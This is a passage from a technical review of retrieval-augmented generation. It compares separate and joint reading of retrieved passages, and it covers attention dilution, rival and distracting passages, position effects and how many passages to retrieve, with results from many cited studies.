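The generator in the 2020 system was BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten passages per question. When testing on question answering, they used 50 passages for RAG-Sequence and 15 for RAG-Token.

The natural comparison is with a model that has no passages, such as Google's T5, which Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained to answer questions closed-book in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. The second row shows the system of Karpukhin and colleagues, which scored each passage and copied a phrase from the best one instead of adding up results across passages.

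| System (best version of each) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, standard test | TriviaQA, Wikipedia test | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book T5 | 35.2 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 42.8 |
| Dense retrieval, copied answer | 41.5 | 57.9 | – | 42.4 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 66.1 | 45.5 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 45.2 |

Both RAG models beat T5 in every comparison, with 626 million parameters, including the passage encoder, against T5's roughly 11 billion. The RAG index holds more than 15 billion further numbers, but these need no training. Copying remained slightly better on the standard TriviaQA test. Lewis and colleagues list somewhat higher scores for T5, apparently from an earlier version of the study by Roberts and colleagues. On those figures, RAG-Token's lead on WebQuestions shrinks to less than one point.

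Exact matching probably also favors systems with retrieval. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% were clearly wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently from the reference, and another 20 were correct answers that the annotators had not listed. The other 17 questions could not be answered without knowing, for example, when they were asked. Roberts and colleagues expected systems that read passages to suffer less from these problems. The reference answers come from Wikipedia articles, so a system that reads Wikipedia is more likely to reproduce their wording.

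To see how much the retriever mattered, Lewis and colleagues froze it in its original state in one experiment and replaced it with BM25 in another. These are the scores on the development questions of Natural Questions, a separate set from the test questions:

| Retriever | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| Dense, frozen | 41.2 | 37.8 |
| Dense, trained with the generator | 44.0 | 43.5 |

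With a frozen retriever, RAG-Sequence scored 9.4 points higher than with BM25. Training the retriever through the generator's answers added 2.8 points for RAG-Sequence and 5.7 for RAG-Token. On a dataset where labelled passages are scarce, this joint training might help a weaker retriever more, as Glass and colleagues found, but it is unlikely to replace the labels altogether.

RAG-Sequence's accuracy on Natural Questions kept rising as Lewis and colleagues supplied more passages, while RAG-Token's peaked at ten. The formulas suggest why. In RAG-Sequence, a useless passage can do much harm only if it makes an entire wrong answer probable, and even then it adds at most its own weight to that answer's total. In RAG-Token, every passage affects every token with its full original weight, however badly it fits the answer so far.

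### Where people still run passages separately

According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025), the usual practice is now to join the passages in one prompt, where the model's attention weights them. Systems still run passages separately mainly when joining them is impossible or takes a lot of compute. *CONCORD* (2026) does this for documents that have to stay isolated from one another. Each can go through a generator locally, and the system then combines the probabilities in a sum like RAG-Token's, but with weights that can change at each step. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) also runs each passage separately, but picks the best-supported next token instead of averaging. It can switch passages at every token to combine evidence, which seems to expose it to the namesake error too.

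In *BERAG*, Chen and colleagues make the strongest recent case for the 2020 approach, using questions about images. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to read passages separately and compared it with the same model trained to read them together. On E-VQA, a test based on Wikipedia, separate reading improved from 50.6 with one passage to 71.8 with 50. Joint reading never scored above 59.4, and it scored 55.5 with 50 passages. With long passages, separate reading also produced its first token sooner, after 10.5 seconds rather than 35.2, because the computation needed to process a prompt grows roughly with the square of its length.

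But more passages did not always help. On Infoseek, another test, the score for separate reading peaked at 44.7 with 10 passages and fell to 42.2 with 50, even though recall kept rising. The method also needs special training, so a builder can't apply it to a commercial model through a prompt alone.

Glass and colleagues likewise attribute part of their system's advantage over an earlier one, which joined the top three passages together, to weighting passages. This comparison is weaker evidence because their system also had a better retriever.

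### What the sum assumes

In *Stochastic RAG*, Zamani and Bendersky (2024) write that most earlier work makes two simplifying assumptions, marginalisation and document independence. They replaced both by treating retrieval as sampling a set of passages without replacement, and improved on the best published results on six of seven datasets. RAG-Sequence, by contrast, can't give credit to two passages that answer the question only when read together.

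The 2020 formulation also assumes that at least one retrieved passage is worth using. REALM relaxed this assumption by adding an empty passage to the list, which could receive the weight when retrieval was unnecessary. Lewis and colleagues tried three versions of the idea and dropped it because none improved their results. Chen and colleagues had more success using it to detect failed retrieval. They trained a model with an empty passage and judged retrieval to have failed whenever that passage received the highest weight. On 256 Infoseek questions, this was correct 93% of the time with one retrieved passage and 83% with five.

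For ambiguous questions, the formula's most important assumption is that there is one right answer, which each passage may or may not support. If Peter Holt were one man and the sources disagreed about his birth, the weights would represent doubt about which source to believe, and adding them up would be a sensible way to settle it. But there are two men, and passages 1 and 2 are both right. The formula treats doubt about which man the user means as doubt about the evidence.

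Under that assumption, agreement between passages counts as confirmation. Suppose the retriever finds a fourth passage that gives 1952 and York, with the same score as passage 2. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.30, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.26. RAG-Sequence now ranks "1952, York" first, by about 0.54 to 0.30. The near tie has become a clear win for the Holt with more passages in the collection, even though the extra passage contains nothing about which Holt the user had in mind.

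## Reading passages together: how extra text takes attention from the evidence

Lewis and colleagues' generator processes one passage at a time, so it cannot compare the passages on the two Peter Holts. Later systems let the model read all the passages together. This change also removed the retriever's weights, which had limited how much any one passage could affect the answer.

### From separate runs to a single prompt

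The first step came the same year, when *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder. The generator's encoder reads each passage separately, together with the question, and turns them into vectors. Its decoder then takes the vectors for all the passages in one long list and writes a single answer from them.

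Encoding passages separately takes less computation than encoding them joined together. Because computation grows roughly with the square of the input's length, encoding 100 joined passages would take about 10,000 times as much as encoding one, while encoding them one at a time takes 100 times as much.

On Natural Questions, Fusion-in-Decoder answered 51.4% of questions exactly right, compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence. Size doesn't explain the gain, since a version with 220 million parameters, about half as many as RAG-Sequence's generator, scored 48.2%. But that version also used more passages, 100 instead of 50, and started from a different pretrained model.

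The decoder had to learn to sort through 100 passages. When Izacard and Grave trained the smaller version of their model with five passages per question and tested it with 100, it scored 37.8% on their development questions. Training with 100 passages from the start gave 46.5%, and briefly training the five-passage model further with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0%.

The decoder never receives the retriever's scores, so when the retriever chooses 100 passages, the decoder's input doesn't show which one ranked first and which ranked hundredth. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes that shuffling the passages doesn't change the model's prediction, so their order doesn't convey the ranking either.

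Fusion-in-Decoder still needs a specially trained generator. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) showed that an ordinary language model can use retrieved text without special training. They put the text before the model's input and changed nothing else. This method also works for commercial models available only through an online service. On several kinds of text, it improved the model's predictions about as much as doubling or tripling its number of parameters. They used only one passage at a time, though they called adding more "conceptually simple".

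In early 2023, a model's context window, the most text it can take as input, was often too small for a long list of passages. *REPLUG* (2023) gives this as the reason for running the model once per passage and averaging the outputs, weighted by retrieval score, much as RAG-Token does. *RA-DIT* (2023) used the same method later that year. But by mid-2023, OpenAI sold a model that accepted 16,000 tokens and Anthropic one that accepted 100,000, and twenty passages of 100 words take up only about 3,000. Putting all the passages in one prompt became the usual design.

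When passages are joined into one prompt, the retriever's scores no longer weight them. The scores can affect only the order of the passages, and only if the software sorts them by score. The model has to determine which passages matter, and it does this through a mechanism called attention.

### How attention is divided

Attention is the step in which a language model draws on earlier text. Before writing a token, the model computes a vector for its current position and scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of this vector and one for that token. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average another set of vectors, which carry the tokens' content. Each layer of the model has many units, called heads, that do this, each with its own scores.

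The conversion is the same one that Lewis and colleagues applied to retrieval scores. If s\* is the score of the evidence and s<sub>j</sub> the score of each other item in the prompt, the evidence's attention share is

a\* = exp(s\*) ÷ (exp(s\*) + Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>)).

Attention weights depend only on the gaps between scores. An item that scores 8 below the evidence gets exp(−8), or 0.00034, times the evidence's weight. An item that scores 0.5 below gets 0.61 times the evidence's weight. The table treats each item as a single unit and uses invented scores.

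| What surrounds the evidence | Combined weight (evidence = 1) | Evidence's attention share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler items, each 8 below | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 1 rival, 0.5 below | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 rivals, each 0.5 below | 3.03 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 filler items, each 8 below | 3.35 | 0.23 |

One rival takes as much attention as about 1,800 filler items. But filler can still do harm, as the last row shows. If the filler grows tenfold, the evidence has to score another 2.3 points above it to keep a 0.75 share of the attention. Experiments are needed to find out whether the score gaps in real models are wide enough for this.

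An attention head's output is a weighted average, so evidence that gets a low share of the attention contributes little to it. When the prompt includes five rival passages that give other answers, three quarters of the output comes from them. In the 2020 design, a rival passage could outweigh the evidence in the final sum, but it couldn't affect how the generator processed the evidence, because that happened in a separate run.

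### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this reasoning on five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the prompt length and the position of the evidence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. In one condition, this text was neutral and consisted of random numbers, random words, or one repeated sentence. In another, it was more sentences about secret codes, each naming one of 51 nouns picked at random.

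Neutral filler did almost no harm. Accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 on four of the five models with up to 4,000 tokens, and Liu found the same when testing Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with up to 32,000 tokens. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens. When competing sentences filled the same space, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

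Because the nouns were random, some of the competing sentences gave a different code for the river itself. These rivals did nearly all the damage. Liu measured it as a loss,

loss = log(probability of the right code with nothing around it ÷ its probability in the full prompt),

which is 0 if the extra text does no harm and 0.69 if it halves the probability. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the average loss was 9 to 110 times as high when at least one rival was present as when there was none. The highest multiples partly reflect how small the loss was without a rival. Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest multiple, 9, but also the largest loss with rivals, 3.24.

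Many of those prompts contained more than one rival. For prompts of 2,048 tokens, Liu also reports how the loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B grew with the number of them:

| Rivals in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |

Sentences about other nouns mattered very little. In a separate test, Liu added up to five of them, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss. So distractors that merely look like the evidence are close to harmless here, unlike rivals, which give a different answer under the same name. The evidence for this is firm only for short prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, and prompts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 on average.

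Part of the loss would remain even if the model read perfectly. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, nothing in the prompt shows which is right, so a perfect reader could only guess and would be right half the time. Liu counted 4821 as correct only because it was the code planted as evidence. Splitting the probability evenly between the two codes would produce a loss of 0.69. The measured loss with one rival was about twice that, which would happen if the model often gave the wrong code a high probability. The experiment is therefore more like a question with two readings than a search for one good passage among bad ones that careful reading could rule out.

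Liu also picked the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence in a short prompt, and measured the average share of their attention that went to the evidence in longer prompts. Competing sentences lowered this share from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss within each model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

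Most of this correlation comes from prompts that contain rivals. In prompts without them, attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, though there was also little loss to explain. Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed, so the result shows that attention share predicts failure, but not that it causes failure. The result also comes from only one artificial task and very small models.

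### Ten thousand documents in one prompt

An experiment with much longer prompts and more natural text gives stronger evidence about the cause. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to do the retriever's job. The whole collection goes into the model's prompt, with a four-digit code attached to each document, and the model has to write the code of the document that answers the question. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

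The analysis splits the output of layer 20 of 28 into the part that came from the evidence and the part that came from everything else. These results are from MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. The attention share is for the six heads in that layer that do most of the searching.

| Documents in the prompt | Evidence's attention share | Evidence's share of the layer's output | Right document named first |
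|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about 36%, so the later layers still received a strong signal, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. Gollapudi and colleagues call this attention dilution.

When the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, the odds of attention falling on the evidence (its share of attention divided by everything else's) dropped by a factor of about 2,800. If all the scores had stayed the same, the added documents would have cut the odds by a factor of only 20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the evidence's own score fell relative to the others.

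The invented example above kept the scores fixed, so it leaves out this effect. Because the model encodes each document separately, the evidence's vectors barely depend on what else is in the collection. The vector that the model compares with them must have changed instead. Perhaps dilution in earlier layers had already degraded it, so that it matched the evidence less well by the twentieth layer. The model was also working with up to 40 times as many documents as in training.

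The larger collections also had more documents competing with the right one. For each of the 400 test questions, the full collection contained the right document and 24 others picked because they closely resembled the question. The 500-document version kept all the right documents but only about 1% of the lookalikes, so most questions had none of their own. Length and competition increased together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The score of a conventional dense retriever built from the same base model also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%.

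Gollapudi and colleagues then tried to reverse the dilution. One method, SSMax, multiplies every attention score by a learned constant times the logarithm of the number of documents. This widens the gaps between scores as the collection grows, as the formula for the attention share requires. With 10,000 documents, SSMax raised the share of questions for which the model named the right document first from 0.2% to about 17%. A second method, routing, uses the model's attention scores partway through its layers to pick the 256 most promising documents, and the later layers attend only to those. Routing alone reached 18.8%, and the two methods together reached 20.0%, almost the same as the dense retriever.

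Routing in effect puts a retrieval step back inside the model, while SSMax changes attention directly and so gives better evidence about the cause. With SSMax and 10,000 documents, the evidence's attention share was 0.019 and accuracy was about 17%. Without SSMax, at 5,000 documents, the share was 0.018 and accuracy was 18.8%. Similar attention shares came with similar accuracy, even though one prompt was twice as long as the other. The comparison isn't perfect, since the SSMax model was trained separately, but it is stronger evidence that attention share affects accuracy than a correlation alone.

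This model did not fail until its attention share fell far below Liu's threshold of 0.35. With 2,500 documents and a share of 0.10, it still named the right document 44% of the time. Probably no single value is safe for every model, so a builder monitoring attention would have to calibrate the threshold for each one.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model with no training for the task, also did worse, falling from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same collections. Outsiders can't inspect its attention, so dilution is only a likely explanation. An ordinary RAG prompt holds a few dozen passages at most, and these results don't show how much harm that many would do. The findings matter more for agentic systems that keep adding search results to the same prompt.

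### Whether length does harm by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted filler between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that the models could still find the facts. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

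The filler in that test consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, even when the spaces came first and the facts stood right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Masking leaves the numbering of the tokens unchanged, so the facts and the question were still tens of thousands of positions apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and 19.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because the masked filler could not have competed for attention, Du and colleagues concluded that length itself lowers accuracy.

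Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and also found large drops, of 11 to 18 points. But masking was similarly harmful on the secret-code task, where the same filler did no harm when unmasked. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points. Liu attributes this to the absence of such gaps in training. Two pieces of text 30,000 positions apart normally have 30,000 tokens between them, and a model may handle the distance badly when those tokens are masked.

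Blank spaces can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and 36.0% with blank spaces. It scored 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text masked. Long runs of spaces are rare in ordinary writing, so the drop with blank spaces may also come from how unusual the input is.

That weakens the masking result, but not the whole case. Du and colleagues also added ordinary, visible essays unrelated to the problems, and with about 26,000 tokens of this text, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.6% to 35.5%. Liu has no comparable test, since the MMLU runs with visible filler stopped at about 4,000 tokens. A model could also manage to look up a code in a long prompt, which takes one step, and still fail at a mathematics problem that takes several. Liu accepts that length may matter for reasoning.

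Larger models lost less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o dropped 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. With the same amount of filler, a Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU but 6.0 on GSM8K, so length alone can't explain its drop on MMLU.

Rivals are the greater danger when a model answers a factual question from retrieved passages, a task closer to looking up a code than to solving a mathematics problem. For questions that take several steps to answer, Du and colleagues offer a remedy that works whichever explanation is right. The model first copies out the relevant parts of the long prompt, then answers from a new, short prompt containing the copy. With 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a test of answering questions from many documents.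 The method needs an extra call to the model, and it helps only if the model copies the right parts. With two Peter Holts in the prompt, the model might copy both or keep the wrong one.

### Where the evidence stands in the prompt

The best-known finding about long prompts is that models answer most accurately when the relevant passage comes first or last, and least accurately when it is in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin et al., 2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages and varied the position of the only one that contained the answer. The others were the highest-ranked passages that did not contain it. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo the gap between the best and worst positions was more than 20 points. At its worst, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower with 20 or 30 passages than the 56.1% it scored with none.

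Builders responded by moving the best passages to the start and end of the list. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the network's design produces the U-shape before any training, and that standard training doesn't remove it. Even so, recent models show much less of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using 20 documents and placing the right one at five different points. The table gives the difference between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

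| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the curves still had a faint U-shape. But with 500 questions per language, a difference of two points is about ten questions, and some of that could be chance. When DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering, their curves were even flatter.

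However, this test was easier than the 2023 one because Li and colleagues picked the other 19 documents at random, so most had nothing to do with the question. Even so, conflicts between documents seem to have caused some of the errors. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the model without extended reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting information.

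Position in the prompt matters far more when the surrounding text resembles the target. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. When the filler was neutral prose and the prompt totaled about 8,000 tokens, accuracy differed by no more than four percentage points between the two positions for any of the five models they tested this way. But when the filler was about 64,000 tokens of other solved mathematics problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems at the end of the prompt and only 8% in the middle. With neutral text of the same length, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end.

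Newer models did better when the filler was solved problems, and three of the four that Zhang and colleagues tested showed almost no drop in accuracy. With unsolved problems as filler, accuracy in the middle position still fell by 16 to 56 points for all four. Many errors came directly from the surrounding text. Among the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. Each accuracy figure is based on only 50 problems, so the smaller drops are uncertain.

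These prompts differ from a RAG prompt because the position of the question varies. When a prompt contains one unsolved problem among hundreds, a model may simply fail to identify which one it has to solve. RAG software can avoid this by putting the question after the passages. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the problem at the end of 8,000-token prompts, all nine models came within four points of their usual accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models they checked were still 10 to 12 points below theirs.

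Other evidence also suggests that the effect of position depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents in several languages, accuracy on questions about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle of the document. But when the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, probably because they relied on shallow cues such as repeated words.

Reordering passages also helps less in a working system than the U-shape suggests. A 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, cited in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), found that position has only a marginal effect in practical RAG. Any passage at the start or end of the list benefits from its position, so sorting by score helps a rival passage if the retriever ranks it first.

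## Choosing how many passages to retrieve

Reordering the passages does little to stop a rival passage from competing with the evidence. Builders have more control over how many passages the model receives. Most systems retrieve the same number of passages, k, for every question. If k is too small, the prompt often lacks the evidence, and if k is too large, the prompt also includes many distractors.

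Recall rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the system retrieves more passages. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, used BM25 to search Wikipedia for answers to Natural Questions, then gave the passages to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Passages | Answer among them | Llama 2 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 22.1% |
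| 4 | 52.4% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 24.5% |

The second passage added 11 points of recall, while the fifth to tenth added just over two points each. Accuracy rose much less. With ten passages, the answer was in the prompt for two thirds of the questions, but the model gave it for only a quarter. (The recall figures are a little generous, because they count any passage with the answer's words in it, even if it doesn't support the answer.)

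### Working out the best k

For a given k, let R be recall, a the accuracy on questions whose evidence is among the passages, and b the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is

accuracy = R × a + (1 − R) × b.

Suppose a longer list raises recall to R′ and changes a to a′, while b stays the same. Accuracy then changes by

(R′ − R) × (a′ − b) + R × (a′ − a).

The first term is the gain from questions whose evidence appears only in the longer list. The second term is the change on questions whose evidence was already in the shorter list, and it is usually negative because the longer list adds distractors.

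In the following invented example, two generators read the same passages, and both answer 10% of questions correctly when the evidence is missing.

| k | Recall | Model A, evidence present | Model A, overall | Model B, evidence present | Model B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 50.0% | 92% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 88% | 63.0% | 92% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 75% | 86% | 67.0% | 91% | 70.8% |
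| 10 | 82% | 82% | 69.0% | 91% | 76.4% |
| 20 | 87% | 76% | 67.4% | 90% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 91% | 70% | 64.6% | 89% | 81.9% |

When k goes from 5 to 10, model A gains 0.07 × 0.72, or 5.0 points, and loses 0.75 × 0.04, or 3.0 points. From 10 to 20 it gains 3.3 points and loses 4.9, so its best k is 10. But k = 10 beats k = 5 by only two points, or six answers on a 300-question test, so a builder might reasonably prefer the shorter list. Model B loses so little to distractors that it keeps improving as k grows, and cost sets the limit. Going from 20 passages to 50 adds 2.3 points and, with 100-word passages, about 4,500 tokens per question.

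A builder can measure the real values by running a system at several values of k, the number of passages retrieved, on a few hundred questions with labelled evidence. The best k may change with the retriever, the generator or the collection.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) measured how accuracy on Natural Questions changed with the number of retrieved passages. It tested four models, including Gemma-2-9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with two retrievers, BM25 and a dense one called e5. With e5, every model's accuracy rose at first and then either levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell slightly, even though BM25 is the weaker retriever. Its top 40 passages contained the evidence for 73% of questions, compared with 90% for e5.

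This is probably partly because a strong retriever finds most of the evidence early, so a longer list adds little recall. A strong retriever's distractors, the passages that don't contain the answer, also do more harm. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues gave three models one evidence passage and a growing number of distractors. Distractors from e5 lowered accuracy more than those from BM25 or those picked at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random distractors well but not retrieved ones.

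The number of passages at which accuracy peaks also depends on the questions. Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the top 5, 10 or 100 passages. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, accuracy rose from 54.8% with 5 passages to 55.5% with 10, then fell to 53.9% with 100. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article, accuracy kept rising, from 37.9% to 40.0% and then 42.7%.

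Studies from 2026 still find that answers can get worse as systems retrieve more passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports settings in which this happened even though longer lists put the evidence in the prompt more often. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of the open model Nemotron-3-Nano rose and then fell as it read more text from NoLiMa, a test whose questions share no keywords with their evidence. With 128,000 tokens of text, the model answered 1.0% of the questions correctly when it read everything and 24.8% when it read only selected chunks.

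### Related passages and random ones

Cuconasu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the evidence was always present. They put it next to the question and added either high-ranking passages without the answer or passages picked at random from Wikipedia. These are Llama 2's results:

| Passages added | Accuracy with related passages | Accuracy with random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
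| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

One related passage cost nearly 14 points. Replacing the retriever with one trained to reject such passages didn't help.

More controversially, Cuconasu and colleagues found that adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. The researchers suggested that the extra text might prevent attention from concentrating too narrowly, but left the explanation open.

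There are good reasons not to pad prompts with random text. In the experiment where the prompt always contained the evidence, the first random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy, and most of the later gain only made up for that loss. Another model, Falcon, fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight random passages. When the evidence was placed farthest from the question, 18 random passages reduced Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7%. The study tested four small models, all compressed to save memory.

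Newer models don't show the benefit. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 270 questions about long documents. It added up to four other documents, either on a similar topic or chosen without regard to topic, and kept the two kinds similar in length.

| Model | Source document only | With 4 random documents | With 4 related documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
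| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Random documents didn't help here, and related documents lowered two models' scores more than random ones did. The differences are small, since one percentage point is fewer than three questions.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small models. Replacing the strongest competing passages with weaker ones, while keeping the number and length of passages fixed, raised the share of exactly correct answers by 6.0 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

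### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Irrelevant passages vary widely in how much harm they do. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, defined a way to measure this. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is

DE = 1 − the probability that the model replies NO-RESPONSE.

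A value near 0 means the model almost always declines, and a value near 1 means it almost always answers anyway. The measurement takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't write a reply. But a model may answer from memory instead of from the passage, so Amiraz and colleagues mainly use the values to compare passages for the same question.

A passage counts as irrelevant here if it neither contains nor implies the annotated answer. If the question asks for the capital of Georgia and the annotated answer is Atlanta, a passage that names Tbilisi counts as irrelevant. That passage would probably score close to 1, even though the model would have read both the question and the passage correctly.

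Amiraz and colleagues collected distractors using ordinary search, with and without a reranker. They also used a search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's, which favours text close to the question but far from the answer. Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage: text on a related topic, a hypothetical situation with a different answer, a denial of a wrong answer, and a wrong answer stated with hedging. The hedged passages were the most distracting of the four on average, and the related-topic passages the least.

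In one example, the question is which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A written distractor describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and states that it is wrong. Falcon-3-3B had both this passage and the evidence in its prompt but still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

One passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Models differ in how easily a passage misleads them, but the ranking of passages from least to most distracting is largely the same across models. A builder could therefore use a small model to find passages likely to mislead a large one.

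Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting to the generator than those lower down. After reranking, the irrelevant passages in the top positions were even more distracting. An irrelevant passage reaches those positions only if both the retriever and the reranker score it highly, and the features that raise its scores may also mislead the generator. Reranking also moves evidence up the list, so this doesn't make it harmful overall.

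The next table shows the results when the prompt contained the evidence and one distractor. Weak distractors have an effect below 0.2, and hard ones have an effect above 0.8. The questions come from Natural Questions, and the losses are averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Accuracy with evidence only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
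| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |

One hard distractor lowered accuracy by between 5.9 and 11.5 points. The 70-billion-parameter model lost the least, though only slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter model. However, a passage counts as hard for a given model if it scores above 0.8 for that model. The table therefore shows that hard distractors exist even for large models, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary search returns one.

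### Evidence that strong models tolerate long lists

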